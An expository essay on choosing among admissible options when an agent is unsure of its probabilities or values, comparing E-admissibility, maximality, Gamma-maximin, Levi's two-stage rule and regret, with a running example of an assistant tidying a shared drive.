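# Choosing among admissible options: second criteria, default actions and asking a human

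## Candidate reward functions and the options they leave open

In decision theory, an option is admissible when the agent's standards of choice do not rule it out. The textbook agent has one scale of values and one probability distribution over the facts. It calculates each option's expected value by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the products. It then takes the option with the highest expected value. If two options tie for the highest, both are admissible.

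The choice is harder for an agent that cannot settle on one way of scoring its options. One option may come out best under one scoring and a different option under another, and the agent has no basis for deciding which scoring to trust. Several options then remain admissible, though they are not equally good, and the agent still has to act, where doing nothing counts as an action.

Most of the theory of this problem comes from work on imprecise probability, where the agent is sure of the values but unsure of the probabilities. Such an agent holds a set of probability distributions rather than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have one definite opinion. An agent that is unsure of the values holds a set of candidate reward functions instead. A reward function gives each option a score, and it is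 a candidate if the agent cannot rule it out as the right one.

### A shared drive and two candidates

Suppose an assistant has the job of tidying a shared drive. Its user wants either more free space or complete records, and the assistant does not know which. It has four options, and each candidate reward function scores them differently:

| Option | If the user wants space | If the user wants records kept |
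|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing (the no-op) | 0 | 0 |
| A: delete old files | 12 | −4 |
| B: copy all to an archive | −2 | 8 |
| C: compress logs | 2 | 2 |

Both columns use the same unit, so a point under one candidate counts as much as a point under the other. This is an assumption, because the usual kind of utility function has no natural zero or unit.

If the agent assigns a probability w to the user wanting space, its best option depends on w. A is worth 12w − 4(1 − w), which is 16w − 4, and B is worth −2w + 8(1 − w), which is 8 − 10w. C is worth 2 and N is worth 0 whatever w is. At w = 0.5 deletion wins, 4 to 3. At w = 0.45 the archive wins, 3.5 to 3.2. So if the agent chooses w arbitrarily, its decision is arbitrary too. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, makes the same point with six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is known only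 to lie between 28% and 70%. The best bet changes twice within that range.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes two kinds of agent. One is committed to a definite probability but cannot yet identify it. Levi calls this imprecision, and ordinary expected value still applies to such an agent. The other has found that the evidence does not support any single number, which Levi calls indeterminacy. In a 1985 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi writes that an agent may refuse to name a number without being confused, having judged that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The assistant's position is one of indeterminacy, since it has no record of what this user prefers and every w from 0 to 1 remains permissible.

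### Three tests for an option

Let r₁, …, rₙ be the candidate reward functions, so that rᵢ(a) is the score of option a under candidate i. A mixture of candidates is a weighted average of them, with weights w₁, …, wₙ that are never negative and add up to 1. One reads each weight as the probability that its candidate is the right one. The expected value of a under a mixture is

V(a; w) = w₁r₁(a) + … + wₙrₙ(a).

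An option a is E-admissible (E for "expectation") if it is best in the menu under at least one candidate or mixture. In symbols, there is some w such that V(a; w) ≥ V(b; w) for every option b in the menu.

An option a is maximal if no single option b on the menu beats it under every candidate, that is, no b has rᵢ(b) > rᵢ(a) for all i.

An option's security level is its worst score across the candidate reward functions, minᵢ rᵢ(a). Γ-maximin ("gamma-maximin") picks the option with the highest security level.

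The same mathematics covers an agent that is unsure of probabilities. The score rᵢ(a) becomes the expected value of a under the i-th probability distribution, which is the sum of pᵢ(s)·a(s) over all states s of the world, and nothing else changes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare the three rules in this form in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three rules reduce to maximizing expected value when the set contains only one distribution.

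Troffaes proves two general relations. Every E-admissible option is maximal, because if b beat a under every candidate, b would also beat a under every average of the candidates, and a could not be best under any of them. Every Γ-maximin option is also maximal, because an option that beat it under every candidate would have a better worst case. But a Γ-maximin option need not be E-admissible, as in the shared drive example.

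Only A and B are E-admissible. The value of A, 16w − 4, rises with w, and the value of B, 8 − 10w, falls. They are equal at w = 6/13 (about 0.46), where both are 44/13 (about 3.38). A is best above that weight and B is best below it, so the higher of the two values is never less than 44/13. C has a value of 2 and N has a value of 0, so neither is best at any weight.

C is still maximal because neither A nor B beats it for every value of w. A beats it only when w is above 3/8, and B only when w is below 3/5. N fails even this weaker test, since C scores 2 and N scores 0 under both candidates. Γ-maximin picks C, whose worst score of 2 is the highest, compared with 0 for N, −2 for B and −4 for A.

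Now suppose the drive has no logs to compress, so C is unavailable. N becomes maximal because no remaining option beats it under both reward functions. Deletion is worse than doing nothing if the user wants records, and archiving is worse if the user wants space. Γ-maximin now picks N, but N is still not E-admissible, since at every weight either A or B is worth at least 3.38 and N is worth 0.

### Whether an option has to be best somewhere

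E-admissibility and maximality disagree about the cautious options, so it matters which is the right entry test. Levi argues for E-admissibility with a similar example. One gamble pays $55 in one state of the world and loses $45 in the other, a second gamble does the reverse, and refusing both pays nothing. Any probability from 0 to 1 is permissible. Refusing is maximal, but it is not E-admissible because it is never best: at even odds each gamble is worth $5, and at any other odds one of them is worth more. Levi then changes the stakes to a gain of $45 against a loss of $55. At even odds each gamble is now worth −$5, so refusing is E-admissible. Maximality gives the same verdict in both versions because it only compares options in pairs and ignores how much better one is than the other. Levi objects that this discards information the agent has.

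He also offers an analogy with belief. Just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible, nobody should judge an option admissible if it is not optimal under any probability they regard as permissible.

A defender of C can reply that the assistant compressing the logs knows only that either A or B has a higher expected value, whatever w is. It does not know which, and A and B are the two options that can do harm, so knowing that one of them is better is of little help.

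That argument can be countered without knowing w. Suppose the assistant chooses by lottery, taking A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. If the user wants space, the lottery is worth 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. If the user wants records, it is worth −0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 8 = 3.2. It beats C under both candidates. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, cite a more general theorem by David Pearce: in a finite problem, if an option is best under no probability distribution, some lottery over the other options strictly beats it. No lottery strictly beats an E-admissible option under every candidate. An agent that may randomise therefore has a reason to pass over C. Once every lottery is on the menu, the dispute disappears, because maximality and E-admissibility then pick out the same options, as the statistician Peter Walley showed for a convex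 set of probabilities that includes its boundary. The two tests also agree on any menu of just two options.

Levi does not rely on the lottery, however. He thinks menus rarely contain every lottery, and points out that if they always did, nobody would ever face a choice between just two things. If an agent cannot randomise, or its user would not accept a coin toss over the old files, the case against C rests on the principle that an admissible option must be best by some permissible weighting. That principle is appealing, but someone who cares about the worst case can reject it without contradiction.

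### Why mixtures matter

Suppose the assistant finds a further option D, worth 5 whichever thing the user wants. D is not the best option under either candidate, since A scores 12 if the user wants space and B scores 8 if the user wants records, so an assistant that consults only the two candidates would rule it out. D is E-admissible if mixtures also count, because it is best whenever w lies between 0.3, where B's score (8 − 10w) equals 5, and 0.5625, where A's score (16w − 4) equals 5. C is still ruled out, because an option that scores the same under both candidates must be worth at least 3.38 to be best at any w, and C is worth less.

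Adding mixtures affects only E-admissibility. It leaves every security level unchanged, because an average can't be lower than the lowest score in it. An option that wins under every candidate also wins under every mixture.

Levi requires the agent's set of probabilities to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture, or weighted average, of its members. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* gives the reasoning behind this view, which is that the averages are the permissible ways of resolving the conflict among the original distributions.

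Seidenfeld and colleagues dispute the requirement with a case about two medical experts. The experts disagree about the probability that a patient has an allergy (0.4 and 0.6) and the probability that the day will be sunny (0.2 and 0.8), but both consider the allergy and the weather independent. One treatment is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and a second is worth 1 if the patient has the allergy and 0 otherwise. A third option is to pay a fee of 0.01 and choose between the treatments according to the weather. Both experts reject this option because, by each expert's own probabilities, it is worth 0.55 and the better treatment is worth 0.60. Under an equal-weight average of their opinions, however, the third option is best, since it is still worth 0.55 and each treatment is worth only 0.50. This happens because the allergy and the weather are correlated under the average,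 although both experts consider them independent.

Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, notes the objections, puts off a full answer and says that he still endorses convexity. As early as the 1970s, he had encountered a related worry that convex sets make independence hard to define. More recent work often does not require convexity. For example, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, drop it from the definition and consider the freedom to use non-convex sets a strength of their method.

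The choice seems to depend on what the weights mean. If exactly one expert is right and w is the probability that it is the first, then sunshine is evidence about which expert to believe, and the link between weather and allergy is not a mistake. If we simply have two opinions, with no probabilities attached, averaging them isn't justified. The weights on the assistant's candidates are probabilities that each candidate is right, so an assistant that thought the two about equally likely would have good reason to choose D. Mixtures therefore count in the shared-drive example.

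### Ties and incomparable options

A and B are incomparable, which means the assistant does not rank either above the other or judge them equal. This differs from a tie, in which the agent judges that two options have equal value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan, who distinguishes an indifferent person, who has determined that the two options are equally preferable, from an undecided person, who has not.

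Small improvements show the difference. Suppose the assistant did have a justified weight of exactly 6/13. A and B would both be worth 44/13, a true tie. If A then improved by one point under each candidate, to (13, −3), perhaps because deletion turned out to be quicker than expected, it would be worth a full point more than B, and the assistant should delete.

Without the weight, the improved A beats the old A under both candidates, but it is still incomparable with B. The improved A leads 13 to −2 if the user wants space and trails −3 to 8 if the user wants records. The two stay incomparable until A has gained 12 points under both candidates, which brings it level with B on records. Any small change to one option's score breaks a tie, but it seldom ends incomparability, which lasts as long as the candidates disagree about the order.

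An agent can toss a coin between tied options and lose nothing in expected value. But the wrong choice between A and B loses 12 points if the user wants records and 14 if the user wants space. Decadt and colleagues accordingly take a set of several remaining options to mean that the agent has rejected everything else and lacks the information to narrow the set further, not that it recommends them all equally.

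### Three kinds of answer, and two yardsticks

When A and B both remain admissible, the assistant has three ways to proceed. It can apply a second criterion, such as Levi's proposal to use a worst-case test on only the E-admissible options. It can fall back on a default, such as an inertia rule that keeps the status quo unless some option beats it under every candidate reward function. Or it can defer by handing the choice to a human or asking the question that would settle it ("do you need the old files?").

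Permissiveness measures how many options a rule allows, and in particular how many departures from the default. Stability measures how little a rule's choice changes when there is a change in the menu, the set of candidate reward functions, the scales on which they score options, or the order in which decisions arise. Neither property makes a rule good on its own, since a rule that allows every option is maximally permissive but doesn't help the agent choose, and a rule that always returns N is perfectly stable.

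The menus used so far already separate the three tests:

| Rule | Menu N, A, B, C | Without C | With D added to all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | A, B | A, B | A, B, D |
| Maximality | A, B, C | A, B, N | A, B, D |
| Γ-maximin | C | N | D |

With N as the default, maximality permits three departures on the full menu, E-admissibility permits two and Γ-maximin permits one. Troffaes's six bets show a similar pattern, with four maximal bets, three E-admissible bets and one Γ-maximin bet. Removing C from the full menu leaves the E-admissible set unchanged, because C was never best under any weighting. But Γ-maximin then permits no departure, so it selects inaction instead of a modest action.

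Another test of stability is how the choice changes when the agent learns more about the candidates. Troffaes points out that as an agent's beliefs become more precise, the E-admissible and maximal sets can only shrink, whereas the set Γ-maximin selects can gain options. Suppose the assistant learns that the user is at least as likely to want space as records, so that w lies between 0.5 and 1. A is now worth at least 4, and B at most 3. E-admissibility drops B, leaving only A, and maximality also leaves only A. Γ-maximin switches from C to A, which had the lowest security level of the four options before the assistant learned this.

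## A worst-case test applied only to E-admissible options

On the shared drive, E-admissibility leaves the assistant with deletion (A) and archiving (B) and no reason to prefer either. Isaac Levi, the philosopher who devised the test, proposed then comparing the worst cases of the E-admissible options and taking the option whose worst case is least bad. An option that is never best stays excluded, however good its worst case. The rule is called lexicographic because the second criterion counts only among options that pass the first, much as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter.

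Levi set out the rule in the article *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and developed it in the book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). His book *Hard Choices* (1986) deals with agents whose values conflict. Levi argues there that people often have to choose before they have balanced their values, and that such a choice can be rational without being optimal, as long as it is admissible. The assistant is in this position because its candidate reward functions differ on what matters on the drive.

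### Three tests in a fixed order

Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, describes a sequence of three tests:

1. E-admissibility removes the options that are not best under any probability distribution the agent regards as permissible.
2. P-admissibility is about keeping options open. It asks whether the agent can make a choice that expresses its suspense between the E-admissible options.
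3. S-admissibility (S for "security") keeps whichever of the remaining options have the highest security level. In a more refined version, the agent breaks ties by comparing second-worst cases, then third-worst cases, and so on.

The P-admissibility test matters most when the choice is about what to believe, because an inquirer can suspend judgment between two hypotheses. Levi thinks it rarely matters in gambling and other practical decisions, and he usually leaves it out. It could matter on a real shared drive, because an assistant that archives everything can still delete the old files next week, but it can't archive them after deleting them. The running example treats the four options as a single final choice, so only the first and last tests apply.

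The worst-case test comes second because expected value already counts each possible loss at its full size, multiplied by its probability. If one option is best under every permissible distribution, the agent's beliefs and values determine the choice, and the worst-case test isn't needed. If the best option depends on which distribution is used, expected value doesn't settle which to choose, and the agent may use another criterion.

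Levi illustrates this with Miss Julie, a character he takes from the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. She is offered a bet on a tennis match between two players she knows nothing about. As far as she knows, player 1's true chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. But her opinions about which chances are likely restrict her own probability p that player 1 wins to between 3/8 and 5/8. The bet pays 7/8 if player 1 wins and loses 1/8 otherwise, so its expected value is p − 1/8, which is at least 1/4 at every probability she considers permissible. Refusing is worth 0, so accepting is the only E-admissible option, and she should accept. If she compared worst cases straight away, she would refuse, because the bet can lose 1/8 and refusing cannot lose anything.

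Gärdenfors and Sahlin propose that an agent grade its probability distributions by reliability and discard the unreliable ones before applying Γ-maximin to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes how reliability would vary across three matches, depending on what Miss Julie knows about the players. If she knows they are evenly matched, the reliable distributions cluster tightly around 0.5. If she has never heard of either player, reliability is spread widely. If she has heard that one player is far better but not which, the reliable distributions lie near the two extremes.

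Levi objects to grades that behave like probabilities. Suppose Miss Julie is torn between a probability of 0.9 and a probability of 0.1 that player 1 will win, and gives the first a probability x of being correct. Her overall probability of a win is then the single number 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), so she is no longer torn. At x = 0.5 it equals 0.5, which is neither of the values she started with. Levi concludes that permissible distributions are not hypotheses that could be true or false, so it makes no sense to call one more probable than another. In the shared drive example, whether the user wants space is a question of fact, and w is the probability of one answer. The assistant cannot also assign probabilities to the values of w, because averaging over them would give it a single value of w, which it does not have.

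For Levi, an agent that applies a worst-case test is using another feature of the options that it cares about, because its beliefs have not settled the choice. It need not expect the worst to happen. B is best only when w is at most 6/13, but an assistant can choose B for its better worst case without coming to believe that w is that low. Levi does not require anyone to care about the worst case. An agent may use a different second criterion or none, provided that it chooses among the E-admissible options.

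### What counts as the worst case

Suppose Miss Julie can pay P for a ticket that pays 1 if player 1 wins. At any price below 3/8, buying has a positive expected value under every permissible probability, so she should buy. Above 5/8 she should refuse. In between, buying is best under some permissible probabilities and refusing under others, so both are E-admissible and she has to choose by security. She could lose P by buying and nothing by refusing, so she refuses. For the same reason she will not sell such a ticket for less than 5/8, so between the two prices she neither buys nor sells.

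The rule can therefore select inaction, and it tends to when there are few options. If the assistant could only delete the old files (A) or do nothing (N), N would be best for w below 1/4 and A for w above it. Both would be E-admissible, and the security test would select N. The same happens if the only options are B and N. N stops being E-admissible only when A and B are both available, because at least one of them is then better than N for every value of w.

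Levi describes three ways to divide up the possible cases, and Miss Julie's refusal depends on which one she uses. If each payoff is a case, the ticket's security level is −P. If each possible value of player 1's true chance of winning is a case, the security level is the ticket's lowest expected value across those chances. This is −P if the chance might be 0, but it would be 0.1 − P if she knew that the chance lay between 0.1 and 0.9. If the only case is that one player or the other wins, the security level is the whole range of the ticket's permissible expected values. At a price of 0.4, that range runs from −0.025 to 0.225. The value of refusing is 0, which lies inside the range, so comparing security levels no longer rules out buying, and she may buy the ticket.

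Levi suspects that few people would divide the cases in the third way, but he would call someone who did so unusual but not irrational. He thinks more than one way of fixing security levels can be rational. In his view, this choice, like the choice of what to value, depends on the agent's goals, moral commitments and professional obligations, which a theory of rational choice does not dictate.

The choice of worst-case measure can change which option Levi's rule selects. Suppose B's score of −2 is an average. If the user wants space, copying everything has a 90% chance of scoring −1 and a 10% chance of filling the drive and scoring −11, and 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−11) = −2. Suppose also that deletion always scores −4 if the user wants records. B then has the better worst expected value (−2 against −4), but A has the better worst outcome (−4 against −11). An assistant that follows Levi's rule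 would archive everything under the first measure and delete the old files under the second, with the same candidate reward functions and weights. Someone has to tell it which kind of safety the user cares about. The comparisons below use the worst expected value across the candidates unless otherwise noted.

### B, although C guarantees 2

On the shared drive, Levi's rule and Γ-maximin disagree on two of the three menus.

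| Menu | E-admissible options, with security levels | Levi's rule | Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, A, B, C | A (−4), B (−2) | B | C |
| N, A, B | A (−4), B (−2) | B | N |
| N, A, B, C, D | A (−4), B (−2), D (5) | D | D |

On the full menu, the assistant archives everything and risks losing 2 points, although compressing the logs would have guaranteed a gain of 2. The rules differ only in which options can enter the worst-case test. Walley allows an agent to apply this test to the maximal options instead of the E-admissible ones. Levi notes that this amounts to applying it to the whole menu, because a Γ-maximin option is always maximal. The assistant would then compress the logs (option C).

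To defend passing over the safe option, Levi describes a choice between two bets on the same tennis match and refusing both, which pays nothing. The first bet pays 55 if player 1 wins and loses 45 otherwise. The second loses 46 if player 1 wins and pays 54 otherwise. As in Levi's example of the $55 and $45 gambles, every probability from 0 to 1 is permissible, and refusing is not best at any of them. Levi's rule picks the first bet because its worst outcome is a loss of 45 rather than 46. Gärdenfors and Sahlin recommend refusing, and in a similar example they call the safe option intuitively the best.

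Levi finds that hard to accept. If Miss Julie learned player 1's true chance of winning, she would take one of the two bets, whatever that chance was. Likewise, the assistant would never compress the logs if it had a definite value for w. Choosing C gives it at least 44/13 − 2, or about 1.38, fewer points of expected value than choosing the better of A and B.

At every weight, some available option is better than C, but this defence does not show that the option the assistant ends up with is better than C. The case against C relies on both A and B, since neither beats C at every weight, and the worst-case test then removes A. The assistant is left with B, which is worse than C whenever w is above 3/5. At w = 0.9, for instance, A is worth 10.4, C is worth 2 and B is worth −1.

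Levi can reply that a weight of 0.9 should count no more than a weight of 0.3, where B is worth 5 and C is worth 2. B is the best choice under some permissible weights, and C is not the best under any. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that being best under some permissible weights matters more than being safe under all of them, which a defender of C denies.

A defender of C can also ask why security should matter so much between A and B but not at all between B and C. The assistant rejects deletion to improve its worst case by 2 points, then ignores an option that would improve it by another 4. The cut-off is also abrupt. If compressing the logs guaranteed 3.3 points, the assistant would still reject it and risk losing 2. At 3.4 points, C would be best for weights between 0.46 and 0.4625, so it would be E-admissible and the assistant would choose it.

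Changing the scores can address part of this worry. Suppose the user minds losses twice as much as equal gains, and the assistant doubles every negative score to reflect this. A becomes (12, −8) and B becomes (−4, 8). Their expected values are 20w − 8 and 8 − 12w, which both equal 2 at w = 0.5. C is also worth 2 there, so it ties for best and becomes E-admissible. Levi's rule then picks C because it has the highest security level. If the candidate reward functions are meant to account for the user's dislike of losses, Levi's rule is right to pass over C under the original scores, because those scores already reflect how bad each loss is. But if the user also wants a guarantee beyond what the scores reflect, passing over C is a defect, which arises because Levi's rule compares security levels only among options that are already E-admissible.

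### When the worst cases are equal

The worst-case test can leave a tie among the E-admissible options. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, including Levi, one bet pays 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, another pays the reverse, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. The probability of the first state may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Applied to all three options, Γ-maximin selects the sure 0.4, because each bet's expected value could be as low as 0.25. E-admissibility rules out the sure 0.4, because at any probability the better bet has an expected value of at least 0.5. The two bets that remain tie on the worst-case test, since both have a minimum expected value of 0.25.

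That leaves the two bets, and a security test cannot separate them. Their lowest expected values are both 0.25, and their worst payoffs are both 0. Comparing second-worst payoffs does not help either, as these are both 1. Levi's rule allows the agent to take either bet. If it happens to take the one that pays in the first state, and the probability of that state is below 0.4, it would have done better with the option it ruled out. (If it can toss a fair coin between the bets, it expects 0.5 in either state.)

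In Levi's tennis example, a one-point difference in worst cases decided between the two bets. The second test can therefore depend on a trivial difference, and it can't decide between options whose worst cases are equal. An agent facing such options needs a further criterion or must pick arbitrarily.

### The Ellsberg urn

The two-stage rule permits a common pattern of choices that no single probability distribution can explain, which is one reason to take it seriously. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays 100 if it covers that ball's colour.

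| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 to 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 to 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

Many people choose "red" over "black" and also choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". An agent with a single probability distribution could not have both strict preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.

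The pattern also seems to conflict with the sure-thing principle, part of the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, that amount should not affect the choice between them. "Red" and "black" both pay nothing on yellow. Changing that payment to 100 for both turns them into "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so the choice should stay the same, but many people reverse it.

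To apply his rule, Levi lets k be the number of black balls, which may be anything from 0 to 60. "Red" is at least as good as "black" when k is 30 or less, and "black" is at least as good when k is 30 or more, so both are E-admissible. The comparison between the other two bets also switches at k = 30, so they are both E-admissible too.

The agent then compares security levels, treating each of the 61 possible compositions of the urn as a case. "Red" is worth 33.3 whatever the composition, but "black" is worth nothing if the urn has no black balls. "Black or yellow" is always worth 66.7, but "red or yellow" is worth only 33.3 if the urn has no yellow balls. The agent therefore chooses "red" from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second, which is the common pattern.

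If the agent counted each colour as a case, the rule would permit the common pattern without favouring it. The worst payoff of every bet would be 0, and the second-worst payoffs would be equal within each pair, so all the bets would remain admissible.

In a footnote to his 1974 article, Levi favoured counting payoffs as the cases. He concedes that a theory built on that footnote would not account for what Ellsberg described. In a 1978 addendum, he withdrew the suggestion that only one way of fixing security levels is rational, which allowed the calculation by composition.

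The theory fits both people who choose this way and people who don't, depending on how they define the worst case, so a sceptic might say that it explains the pattern too easily. Levi accepts this dependence. He does not claim that everyone ought to follow the common pattern, and he points out that Ellsberg didn't either. For his purposes it is enough that the theory permits the pattern, which is a reasonable standard for a theory of what is rationally permissible. But the theory predicts little about behaviour until someone finds out, independently of the choices, how people divide up the cases.

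Levi also denies that the pattern violates the sure-thing principle, because the principle applies to preferences and the agent has no strict preference in either pair of bets. He holds that an agent that takes "red" because it is safer does not prefer "red" to "black". The two bets are incomparable in expected value, and the agent uses a second criterion to choose between them.

### Whether the second test is only a tie-breaker

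The philosopher Katie Steele doubts that the second test is as harmless as this reply suggests. In *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007), she agrees with much of Levi's approach. She thinks there are good reasons to represent belief by a set of probabilities, and that doing so can make the Ellsberg choices rationally permissible. But the set alone does not explain why someone would settle on one bet in each pair. Levi explains the choice by security considerations, which on Steele's account he regards as an innocuous way to break ties. Steele finds a lexicographic rule of this kind very plausible, but she argues that it departs from expected utility theory more seriously than Levi admits. Levi presents it as giving up only the ordering axiom, which requires an agent to rank all its options.

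The urn example gives her claim some support. Under E-admissibility alone, an agent may choose either bet from either pair, whatever the payment on yellow. The reversal appears only when the agent also applies the worst-case test. Schervish and colleagues similarly find that the E-admissibility part of Levi's rule respects the independence axiom, the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries. For example, if two options both fail E-admissibility, a lottery between them fails it too. The rule's second part, the ranking by Γ-maximin, violates the axiom.

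The second test also doesn't behave like an ordinary tie-breaker, since even a small fee on one option would end a true tie. Suppose the agent has to pay 30 to bet on "red" and nothing to bet on "black". After the fee, "red" is worth 3.3 whatever the composition of the urn. This is still more than "black" is worth if the urn has two black balls or fewer, so both bets are E-admissible. The security levels are 3.3 for "red" and 0 for "black", so the agent pays the fee. It would pay up to almost 33.3, the full value of the bet, because of a test that was supposed to be secondary.

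Levi can answer this because he never claimed that the options were equal in value. Options can remain incomparable even when their scores change a lot, so a criterion that decides between them will outweigh large fees. He could also say that the agent's preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle even though its choices do not fit a single set of preferences. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, independently supports the idea that such choices can be rational, arguing that an agent that looks for robust options will legitimately violate standard consistency conditions.

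These replies make Levi's position coherent, but they do not show that the second test is a minor addition. Security decides every choice that E-admissibility leaves open, unless the security levels are equal. On the shared drive, the assistant's weights are unrestricted and its candidates disagree sharply, so E-admissibility leaves many choices open. Concern for the worst case would therefore explain much of the assistant's behavior to a user who saw only its actions.

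### How the description of outcomes affects the first test

Another objection to E-admissibility is that its results depend on how finely the agent describes the outcomes when the agent is unsure of both its probabilities and its values. For this case, *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* defines an option as E-admissible if it maximizes expected utility for some pair of a permissible probability function and a permissible utility function. The objection is to what Levi calls the cross product rule, which allows every permissible probability function to be paired with every permissible utility function. Levi cites a 1990 discussion note by Leeds as one source of the objection.

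Two tennis matches can show how this happens. Suppose an agent is torn between two distributions. Under one, player 1 has a probability of 0.8 of winning each match, and under the other the probability is 0.2. Both treat the matches as independent, and the agent also permits every average of the two. It has three options:

- If player 1 wins the first match, receive a ticket that pays 1 if player 1 also wins the second.
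- If player 1 loses the first match, receive a ticket that pays 1 if player 1 also loses the second.
- Receive 0.3 for certain.

If the agent describes the outcomes in full, the first option is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under one distribution and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under the other. The second option has these values reversed. Under any weighted average of the distributions, at least one of the two options is worth 0.34 or more, so the sure 0.3 is not E-admissible.

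Now suppose the agent treats each ticket as a single outcome with its own utility. The ticket on a second win is worth either 0.8 or 0.2, and the ticket on a second loss is worth 0.2 or 0.8 respectively. The cross product rule lets the agent combine a probability of 0.8 for the first win with a utility of 0.2 for the ticket on a second win, although neither of the original distributions pairs those numbers. Each uncertain option is then worth 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the sure 0.3 is best under this combination and becomes E-admissible. Levi's rule selects it because it also has the highest security level.

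Levi calls the objection serious but thinks he can answer it, and he replies in other work, including *The Covenant of Reason* (1997). One natural repair is to describe every outcome as finely as the agent's beliefs allow, which would rule out the odd combination in the tennis example. But the agent then needs a reason to prefer the finer description. In the worst-case test, Levi can leave the choice of description to the agent's values. That is harder in the first test, which is meant to establish what the agent's existing beliefs and values rule out before the agent makes any further value judgement.

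## Regret, breadth of support and chance as second criteria

The security test selects archiving (B) over deletion (A), but it doesn't measure what the assistant gives up by choosing the safer option. If the user wants space, archiving everything scores 14 points less than deleting the old files. The main alternatives to the security test all select A from this pair, but their selections differ when the set of options changes.

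### Regret

An option's regret under a candidate reward function is the gap between its score and the best score on the menu under that candidate. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. In the shared drive example, the best scores are 12 if the user wants space and 8 if the user wants records.

| Option | Regret if the user wants space | Regret if the user wants records | Largest regret |
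|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| A: delete old files | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| B: copy all to an archive | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| C: compress logs | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Minimax regret picks C from the whole menu. Among the E-admissible options alone, it picks A, with a maximum regret of 12 against 14. The best score under each candidate is the same in both calculations, because the option that achieves it is E-admissible by definition. Including mixtures of candidates doesn't change these results, because an option's regret is always largest at one end of the range of w.

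Regret leads to inaction much less often than security does. If the only options are A and N, security selects N, but minimax regret selects A, because doing nothing could miss a gain of 12 while deletion could lose only 4. If the only options are B and N, minimax regret selects B, because doing nothing could miss a gain of 8 while B could lose only 2.

This happens because regret counts a missed gain the same as a loss of equal size. A user who has just lost irreplaceable files may disagree, and if so, the scores should already count the loss as larger. Like security, regret also compares points under one candidate with points under another, so it needs the common unit that the example assumes.

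### Breadth of support

Another approach favours the option that is best under the widest range of weights. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) calls this breadth the extent of E-admissibility. If each permissible distribution is one expert's opinion, the extent shows how much the experts could disagree and still all consider the same option best.

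Let M be the set of permissible distributions, and let Mₐ be the part of M under which option a has the highest expected value. Jansen and colleagues measure the size of Mₐ in two ways:

- The maximal extent is the greatest distance between any two distributions in Mₐ.
- The uniform extent is the radius of the largest cube-like shape that fits inside Mₐ.

In their example, the first of two states has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8. One option pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, and another pays the reverse. Betting on the first state is best when that state's probability is between 0.5 and 0.8, so this option's maximal extent is 0.3. Betting on the second is best when the first state's probability is between 0.3 and 0.5, which gives a maximal extent of 0.2. The uniform extents are half as large, at 0.15 and 0.1.

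On the shared drive, A is best from w = 6/13 to w = 1, which is 7/13 of the range, or about 0.54. B is best over the remaining 0.46. The uniform extents are about 0.27 for A and 0.23 for B. Both measures favour A.

Larger problems need a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear constraints. To compute the maximal extent for option a, the agent runs the program once for each state. Each run finds two permissible distributions under which a is at least as good as every alternative and whose probabilities for that state differ as much as possible. The maximal extent is the largest of these differences.

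Computing the uniform extent takes only one program, which finds the central distribution that allows the largest radius ε. Each corner of the shape around that distribution comes from adding ε to the probability of one state, or subtracting it, and spreading the opposite change evenly over the other states. Every corner must be permissible and must leave option a the best. Checking the corners is enough because Mₐ is convex, so it also contains every point between them.

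The two measures can conflict when there are more than two candidates. Suppose option X scores 1, 1 and 0 under three candidates, and option Y scores 0, 0 and 19. X is best when the third candidate's weight is at most 0.05, and Y is best when it is at least 0.05. X is best both when the first candidate is certain and when the second is, so it has the largest possible maximal extent, 1, compared with 0.95 for Y. But the weights for which X is best form a long, thin strip covering only about 10% of the space of possible weights, and X's uniform extent is 0.025, compared with about 0.32 for Y. Jansen and colleagues advise considering both measures together, which gives more information, but an agent that has to choose between X and Y still needs to decide which measure to follow.

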